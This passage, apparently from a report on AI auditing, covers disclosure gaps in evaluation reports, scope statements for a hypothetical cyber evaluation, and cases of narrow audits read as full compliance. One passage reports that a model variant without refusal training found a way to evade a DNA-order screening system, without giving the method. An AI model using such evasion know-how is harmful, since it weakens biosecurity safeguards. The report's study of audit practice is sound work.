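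None of these lists includes a grade for how much deception by the developer the auditor could have detected. A report that used the AI Assurance Levels would add one.

A fixed template makes missing information obvious, but may fit some audits badly, because reviewing an argument about sabotage has little in common with counting passes on 200 tasks. AISI reports that members of the Network discussed how flexible a template should be but did not settle the question. A reasonable compromise is to fix the questions about the auditor, access, payment, exclusions and expiry, which apply to any audit, and let the technical part vary.

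### What published reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues compared their list with 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside evaluators, dated from October 2023 to February 2025.

| Information | Reports that gave any (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Auditors' expertise | 12 |
| Access or resources | 7 |
| Auditors' background | 3 |
| How auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 |
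| What would make the findings obsolete | 0 |

Only three reports, all from developers, said anything about contracts or selection, and they mostly described the people hired as a human comparison group rather than the auditors. The outside evaluators Apollo, METR and AISI were not the most open about their independence in this sample. Their seven reports all scored zero on contracts and selection, and only three of the seven gave any information about access or resources.

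The scores measure disclosure, so a report that honestly describes a poor test could score well. They are also coarse, with 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a comprehensive account. Many of the 18 reports that mentioned limitations did so only in general terms. Practice may have improved since the sample ended in February 2025, particularly among evaluators that have adopted AEF-1.

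Rules and company policies gave auditors little reason to disclose more. Of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for information about the integrity of the process and two for information about auditors' access and resources. Three of the ten experts they interviewed said that the timing of an audit can conflict with commercial pressure to release models quickly. Readers can judge how much that pressure affected the audit if the report gives the dates of the work.

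A more recent example is SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a public summary of a longer technical report. The table compares the summary with the six kinds of information on an audit card.

| Audit card item | What the summary gives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics did the manual tests | Their number and experience |
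| What | A launch candidate and a variant without refusal training; abilities relevant to biological misuse; a later check of safeguards | Conditions that would make the findings obsolete |
| How | Four knowledge tests, three sets of multi-step tasks, and manual exploration by experts | Most technical detail, which is in the full report |
| Access | Several versions of the model, with OpenAI's biological content filters off | How long SecureBio had, and what the work cost |
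| Integrity | OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's abilities, but SecureBio controlled the method | Who paid, and whether OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Review | Plain definitions of technical terms | Whether anyone outside SecureBio checked the work |

This disclosure is better on independence than the older reports, since readers learn that OpenAI gave advice and who made the decisions. SecureBio also writes that the main version was "stated to be the representative launch candidate", which shows that it took this on trust. The clearest gap is that the summary doesn't mention funding, though SecureBio promises to disclose its funding, or the lack of it, in all public-facing reports. One sentence would be enough, and many people will read only the summary.

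### Two scope statements for Model M

An auditor of Model M's scores could write this:

> We checked how the evaluator graded and totalled 200 attempts by Model M, which its records identify as version 1.2. The evaluator ran the attempts on 3–7 August 2026, and we re-graded them between 17 and 28 August. We saw the 200 transcripts, the original grades and the written scoring rules. We relied on the evaluator for the model version, the safeguards, the soundness of the tasks and the completeness of the records. We did not examine the choice of tasks, the harness, the limit of 2 million tokens or any other run. Readers should stop relying on our total if transcripts are found to be missing or altered, or if the evaluator withdraws faulty tasks or changes its scoring rules. The total does not apply to any other version of the model.

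An auditor of the test conditions would need a different statement:

> We examined whether the evaluator's tests support the claim that Model M, version 1.2, falls below its threshold of solving 30% of 200 cyber tasks. We worked from 1 to 25 September 2026. We saw the configuration files, harness code, network logs, usage records and all 400 transcripts from two runs. Both runs used a variant without refusal training, with filters off. The second run, which we requested, allowed 20 million tokens per task and used a stronger harness. We relied on the developer's statement that this variant otherwise matches the released model. We did not fine-tune the model, test its safeguards or examine other kinds of attack. Readers should stop relying on our result if the developer changes the model, or if someone shows that the model had seen the solutions.

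In each statement, auditors should also say who paid them and who could change the text, for example: "The developer paid a fixed fee. It could redact trade secrets but did not have to approve our conclusions."

Staufer and colleagues call the conditions at the end of each statement "obsolescence criteria". Their examples are substantial fine-tuning, changes to a system's components and changes in how people use it. After such a change, a correct statement that 46 recorded attempts passed in August 2026 is still correct, but a reader is no longer justified in using that number to judge the model currently on sale.

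The conditions an auditor must list also depend on the result. Model M's 74 passes in the second run put it above the threshold, and a better harness later couldn't change that finding. If the model had solved only 50 tasks, the auditor would have needed to list several more events that could invalidate a finding of "below the threshold", including a better harness, successful fine-tuning by an outsider and cheaper tokens.

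The last of these could happen without any change to Model M. Suppose an attacker can afford 2 million tokens per task today. On the earlier estimate, the score crosses 30% at about 6.3 million tokens. If token prices fell by 68%, the same money would buy about that many, and a claim that was reasonable for that attacker's budget would become false.

An auditor can't foresee every such event, so a fixed expiry date also helps. New York City's one-year limit on bias audits is simple to apply, but a developer may release several new versions in a year. It would be safer for a report to expire on a set date or at the first listed change, whichever came first. The auditor could also promise to publish corrections, as SecureBio does.

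### Secrets and public summaries

Auditors sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, and the reason determines whom they withhold it from. The public must not see instructions for making a pathogen. A developer's competitors, and possibly the auditor's other clients, must not see the developer's trade secrets. The developer itself must not see test questions and answers, because it could train its next model on them.

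SecureBio withholds hazardous material after checking it against a list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, consulting outside experts, or both. It redacts protected intellectual property. To protect its tests, it keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on tasks it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may already have been exposed to them. SecureBio also puts searchable marker text in its test files to reveal leaks, and gives developers overall scores rather than scores for each task so that they can't train towards particular tasks.

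How much an audit report withholds should depend on how sensitive the information is. AISI notes that disclosing methods can make a dangerous ability easier to reproduce, but that this is less of a concern for tests such as public benchmarks. Model M's auditor might have to withhold a working attack that the model wrote, but it could disclose the token limit, which wouldn't help anyone attack a network. Commercial confidentiality doesn't justify leaving out who paid for the report.

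A common compromise is to give the full report to a regulator or the company's board and a summary to the public. Illinois will require both a summary and a redacted report, while California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to deliver a detailed report only to the client. A board can act on confidential findings quickly, but it is part of the audited company and may prefer not to publicise a bad result. A regulator is more independent and can check whether the summary fairly reflects the full report.

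This works only if somebody at the regulator has the time and knowledge to read the full report. Two of the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said policymakers often read evaluation reports at a high level. Even the confidential version should therefore state its conclusion and limits plainly.

It also matters who writes the summary. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. If the developer writes the only public account, the auditor should at least have the right to correct it.

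SecureBio's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol show how easily omitting a result can mislead readers. A variant without refusal training reliably found a known but inconvenient way to evade one commercial system for screening synthetic DNA orders, while the safeguarded launch candidate refused the task. Reporting only the first result would make the product look more dangerous than the evidence showed, and reporting only the refusal would hide what the underlying model could do. A public summary can leave out the evasion method without misleading anyone, but it must identify which version produced each result.

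*Independent Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, calls disclosure of an audit's scope and methodology "critical" to understanding, comparing and trusting the result. It also reports one commenter's view that, if auditors can be liable for false assurance, audits should come as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. A yes-or-no answer is easier to defend in court and to summarise, but it is useless to readers who don't know the question, so the scope matters more when the conclusion is short.

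A summary can omit details, but not limits that would change how a reader uses the conclusion. It has to include the exact claim, the result, the model version, the main test conditions and the date. It also has to state what the auditor accepted without checking or did not examine, how confident the auditor is, who paid, who could edit the text, and when the finding expires. SecureBio adds a useful rule, which is to disclose whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions.

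All of this fits in a paragraph. For the audit of Model M's test conditions, it might read:

> In September 2026 we found that Model M, version 1.2, exceeds its cyber threshold of 30%. With refusals and filters removed, it solved 37% of 200 tasks, using up to 20 million tokens per task. The developer told us that the version we tested otherwise matches the released model, but we did not verify this. We did not test the safeguards on the public product. The developer paid us a fixed fee and removed some trade secrets from this report, which did not affect our conclusion. This result does not cover later versions, and it should not be relied on if someone shows that the model had seen the solutions.

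## Why a narrow audit is read as full compliance

Model M's developer will probably write "independently audited" in its advertising rather than a paragraph that long. A customer may then conclude that the developer complies with the law. Even a customer who knows that the auditor only re-graded 200 attempts can reach that conclusion, because each step towards it looks reasonable.

### From "audited" to "compliant"

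Suppose a law requires developers to test their models for cyber risks in the strongest harness available, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. An auditor has confirmed that Model M solved 46 of the 200 tasks in its first run. To conclude that the developer complies, the customer needs five premises:

1. The auditor found a claim true. Here, the recorded score of 23% is correct.
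2. The claim covers the system people use. The developer may have replaced version 1.2 since the test.
3. What held in testing also holds in use. An attacker may spend more than 2 million tokens per task.
4. The claim is what the law requires. It isn't, because the evaluator used a basic harness when a stronger one was available.
5. The law requires nothing else. It does, because the developer must also prevent theft and report incidents.

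If all five premises were true, the developer would comply, but the auditor established only that the score is correct.

Confirming one premise adds little confidence that all of them are true while the others are in doubt. Suppose a reader thinks each of the five premises is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. If an audit raises the first premise to 99%, that chance rises only to 65%. In practice the premises aren't independent. A developer that grades its tests carefully may also be careful about security, so a good audit result may justify somewhat more confidence than this.

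The table shows which premises each kind of check can support if it goes well.

| Premise | Audit of scores | Audit of test conditions | Methodology review | Management-system certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Yes, for the recorded score | Yes, if the auditor also checks the scores | Partly, because the reviewer relies on the developer's results | Yes, but the claim is about procedures |
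| It covers the system in use | No | Yes, if the auditor matches the versions | Only if the reviewer checks | Only if the certificate's scope includes the system |
| What held in testing holds in use | No | Partly | Partly | No, though the procedures may catch some changes |
| The claim is what the law requires | Only if the law asks for that score | Only if the test meets the law's conditions | Only if the reviewer compares the method with the law | Only if the law asks for such a system |
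| The law requires nothing else | No | No | No | No |

To support the last premise, an auditor would have to go through the law obligation by obligation, much as auditors of online platforms do in the EU.

### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company or system from a partial or simplified view of it. They describe four ways this can happen, and the auditor's finding may be correct in each.

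Portfolio blindness is assuming that all of a developer's systems are like its most visible or best-behaved one. For example, an auditor may find good controls on a public chatbot while the developer's staff use an unaudited internal agent with much broader permissions.

Configuration drift happens when settings change after the audit. A developer could keep the same model but relax a filter or add a tool a week later, and the audit results would no longer apply to the product on sale.

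Parts that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. A model might refuse to write an attack program in one conversation but supply harmless-looking pieces of it in several others. Conversely, strong controls can make a product low-risk even if the model inside it has dangerous abilities.

The fourth error is to check the wrong security boundary. A company may protect its public interface with good login checks and usage limits but store the model's weights on poorly defended servers. A thief who took the weights could run the model without the audited filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

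They conclude that auditors should give priority to examining the company as a whole, though a particular audit may cover less. This advice is more useful for assessing risk than for assessing compliance. If a law covers only public products, an auditor can ignore an internal AI agent and still be right that the company complies. But a reader who concludes from the audit that the company's work is safe may be wrong.

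### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates from recorded interviews and games. The privacy group EPIC (2021) complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. About a year later, in January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy led by the writer Cathy O'Neil, and quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

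ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) does contain those words, but they refer only to pre-built assessments for candidates early in their careers. The original sentence began "The assessments". HireVue replaced "The" with its own name in brackets, so readers could take the finding to cover all of its products. ORCAA had not audited HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes chosen by the client, such as sales.

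HireVue also called the audited use "representative". ORCAA had written that this use was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business, and that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a case that would raise hard questions about fairness.

ORCAA's accuracy check was narrow even for the pre-built assessments. It found that the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. This doesn't show that high scorers do well in the job. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which fixes the company had made.

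Low (2021) reposted an article by a critic who had read the audit and accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing". The critic objected that ORCAA had not examined the assessments that drew complaints, including those with facial analysis. ORCAA's report mentions visual analysis mainly to record that HireVue was phasing it out. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) used the case to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are simply good publicity.

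HireVue has a reasonable defence. Its announcement mentioned early-career hiring and linked to ORCAA's report, so a careful reader could find the audit's limits. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, from the human resources association SHRM, carried a clarification that the audit was not comprehensive. Zuloaga (2021) promised further audits in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog on the day of the announcement. Nobody had required HireVue to hire an auditor.

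ORCAA's own wording made the misreading easier. "Work as advertised" is unclear unless the reader knows what HireVue advertised. ORCAA also wrote that HireVue ensures "every assessment complies with the major legal fair-hiring standard" on race, ethnicity, gender and age. A reader could take "every assessment" to include the custom ones.

### Certificates in press releases

Lumanity (2026), a company that helps drug makers bring products to market, announced in February 2026 that it had earned ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It described such certification as "independent assurance that AI-enabled solutions meet the highest global standards for safety".

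A certificate for how a company manages its AI is only indirect evidence that its products are safe. Lumanity correctly called ISO/IEC 42001 a standard for management systems elsewhere in the announcement, but in its sentence about safety it went from the management system to the products. A drug company might take that sentence to mean that somebody had tested the software for dangerous errors. Lumanity also didn't name the certifier in the announcement or say which products or departments the certificate covers.

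An announcement by Sauce Labs (2026), a software-testing company, is much more informative. The company named the certifier (NQA), the body that had accredited NQA, and the two AI products within the certificate's scope, and explained that the certificate concerns a documented management system. But its chief technology officer also said in the announcement that the certificate confirms its AI is "transparent, accountable, and safe for the enterprises that depend on us". The company made this broad claim even though it had named the scope, which customers can use to check the claim.

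### The expectation gap

Accountants have argued about this kind of misunderstanding for decades. ACCA, an accountancy body, traces the term "expectation gap" to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, a lawyer for an accounting firm. He used it for the difference between the performance accountants expect of themselves and what users of financial statements expect of them.

In a 1993 study in New Zealand, Brenda Porter divided the audit expectation gap into three parts. She surveyed groups including auditors, company officers, financial analysts, journalists and members of the public about 30 suggested duties of auditors. The shares in the table come from *The audit expectation gap*, Quick's 2020 review of the research. The AI examples were added for this report.

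| Part of the gap | Meaning | Share | A similar case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient standards | The public reasonably expects a duty that the rules don't impose | 50% | A job seeker expects an audited hiring tool to have passed a fairness test, but New York's law sets no pass mark |
| Unreasonable expectations | The public expects more than auditors can reasonably do | 34% | A customer expects proof that nobody will ever make Model M solve 30% of the tasks |
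| Deficient performance | The public thinks that auditors perform their existing duties badly | 16% | An auditor re-grades too few transcripts to support its conclusion |

If these shares applied to AI, teaching readers to expect less would close only about a third of the gap. But the shares vary by country. In later research that Quick reviews, unreasonable expectations were the main cause in the UK, while deficient standards remained the main cause in New Zealand. The shares may also differ for AI audits, but the three causes are still worth separating.

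Porter's division of the audit expectation gap does not account for a company that exaggerates its own audit. Financial auditors give their opinions in fairly standard wording, and investors can read them alongside the accounts. But many people learn about an AI audit from the developer's announcement. Readers of HireVue's announcement could have had reasonable expectations of auditors and still misunderstood what ORCAA had checked.

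Another of Quick's findings is closer to the HireVue case. In a 2012 American study, many investors wrongly thought that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements. Professional investors did better, but many of them made the same mistake.

### Do readers notice the level of assurance?

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, tested whether readers understand how much less an auditor does for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance. They showed MBA students and experienced auditors a company's disclosure about its water management. Some participants read that the disclosure had received limited assurance, and others read that it had received reasonable assurance. The researchers also varied whether the company reported mainly for investors or for a wider public.

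The students, who stood in for ordinary investors, were less confident in the information when it had only limited assurance, but still more confident than the auditors were. With reasonable assurance, the difference between the two groups disappeared. The students therefore noticed the lower level of assurance but didn't reduce their confidence enough.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether readers notice the difference. *Too Good To Be True* (Baier, Göttsche and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2003 study in which shareholders noticed it and a 2009 study of 126 master's students in which the level of assurance had no significant effect on how credible they found a report. In *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, participants mistakenly thought limited assurance was stronger than reasonable assurance. The names may have misled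 them, since "reasonable" doesn't sound especially strong in ordinary English.

These experiments used company reports, and many of the participants were students. Professional buyers of AI might do better, especially if they have time to ask questions. But the participants saw the auditor's wording or at least the level of assurance, whereas a customer who reads "independently audited" in an advertisement sees neither. The experiments are good evidence that AI auditors can't rely on readers to know the technical terms, but they don't show how often people misread AI audits.

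### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Companies with more to hide may have more to gain from a certificate. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied this with seals from TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The paper compared about half a million popular websites using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed. It also installed any software the site offered and checked it for spyware.

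| | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a TRUSTe seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Sites without one | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |

Sites with a seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy by this measure. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-assessments and charged up to $7,999 a year. According to a source Edelman cites, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

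TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe's rules covered matters such as what a site disclosed about its use of personal data, and didn't restrict spyware or the number of emails. A site could therefore improve its privacy policy, meet TRUSTe's rules and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that SiteAdvisor's tests measured what users cared about.

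Edelman used Bayes' rule to show that a seal should make a reader more confident in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

Suppose 80 of 100 AI developers comply with a law. If a certifier approves 60 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20, then 60 of the 75 certified developers comply. That is 80%, the same as the rate among all 100, so a customer learns nothing from the certificate. If the certifier checks more strictly and approves only five of the 20, the share rises to 60 of 65, or 92%.

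The study applies best to cheap certificates that many little-known AI vendors can get by describing their own practices. It is less relevant to the few largest developers, which are already closely scrutinized, and to auditors who run their own tests. It also doesn't show that seals made websites worse. Nearly 95% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

### Who is responsible?

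When an auditee's announcement claims more than the auditor found, the auditee usually deserves most of the blame, because it knows the audit's scope, chooses the words and benefits from the misunderstanding. HireVue, for example, already had ORCAA's report when it wrote "representative".

Auditors are responsible for conclusions that are easy to misuse. ORCAA could have named the pre-built assessments in the sentence that HireVue was most likely to quote. A certifier isn't to blame for every advertisement its clients run, but it has less excuse if it learns that one is misleading and does nothing.

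The standard is at fault when an accurate description of an audit still misleads people, such as when a company tells job seekers that its hiring tool had the audit New York requires. The remedy in that case is to change the law or rename the audit.

Readers are least to blame, because they often can't see what the auditor did. A large company's purchasing department is an exception. It can ask for the full report before it signs a contract, and shouldn't accept a press release instead.

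### Do the remedies work?

Clearer wording works best when it gives readers a direct comparison. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* tested statements that compare the evidence and confidence behind limited and reasonable assurance. Readers couldn't tell the two kinds of report apart without these statements, but better-informed and less-informed readers both could when the statements appeared in both kinds.

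A more detailed report doesn't always help readers see the limits of an audit. In *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, researchers varied the description of an auditor's work on greenhouse gas figures. Readers' confidence hardly changed whether the report included a procedure essential for reasonable assurance or explicitly ruled it out. Quick also describes a British study in which a longer audit report raised readers' expectations about matters it didn't cover.

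Marking the audited parts of a document can backfire. Baier and colleagues tested sustainability reports in which auditors had checked only some topics. When visual marks identified those topics, readers found the report less credible if the auditor had checked more of the important ones. The researchers think readers mistook an honest signal for a false one.

An AI auditor should state the audit's most important limit next to its conclusion, in plain words. For Model M, it could write, "We checked the grading. We did not check whether the test was hard enough, which would have taken much more work." A statement like this is easier to understand than a long list of procedures, though the auditor should still publish the list for specialists.

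Even the best wording doesn't help if the auditee leaves it out. Auditors can control by contract how clients use their names, for example by requiring approval of any sentence that describes the findings. With such a clause, ORCAA could have restored the word "pre-built" before HireVue published its announcement. But an auditor that depends on the client for future work may be reluctant to object. Auditors can also publish their own account alongside the client's, as SecureBio does. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) instead directed readers to a magazine article and to HireVue for the full report.

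Another approach is to name the people who may rely on the audit, such as an insurer or a regulator. This works well if the auditor accepts a duty to them and designs the audit for their needs, but it doesn't correct anyone else's misunderstanding. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, even though websites displayed the seals to win those users' trust. The clause may have protected TRUSTe in court, but it didn't help users who saw only the seal.

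Liability would give certifiers a stronger reason to be careful. Without it, a certifier earns a fee for approving a bad site and nothing for refusing it, so Edelman suggests that certifiers might be liable for their most serious mistakes if they fail to take reasonable care. But liability would raise prices and might lead auditors to write even narrower conclusions. It would also miss cases like HireVue's, in which the auditor's finding may be right but the client overstates it. A rule against misleading advertising would fit those cases better, because it would apply to the company that wrote the announcement.

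### The case for narrow audits

ORCAA's narrow audit still led HireVue to find a problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because the videos contained too little material. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It began scoring those answers automatically and reported that the gap in human review had closed. ORCAA didn't verify the change, and equal rates of review don't prove that the scores are fair.

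Demanding a full audit could leave the public with no audit, because broad audits are expensive and a smaller company might refuse. ORCAA noted that most companies never commission an independent audit of their algorithms.

TRUSTe's competitor BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely. Only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests, although the sample was too small for Edelman to be confident that these sites were better than average. But BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had taken part.

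A narrow audit may also lead to broader ones. HireVue hired DCI Consulting to examine its algorithms for bias by race and gender across several job levels and uses, starting in January 2023. New York was then preparing to enforce its audit law, so the law may have influenced HireVue more than its experience with ORCAA did.

None of this justifies describing a narrow audit as a broad one. HireVue could have kept every benefit of ORCAA's work and still said in its announcement that the audit covered "pre-built assessments for early-career hiring". Some companies might commission fewer audits if they had to describe them that precisely. The public would not learn of any faults those audits would have found, which is a real loss, but customers would no longer mistake a narrow audit for proof of compliance.
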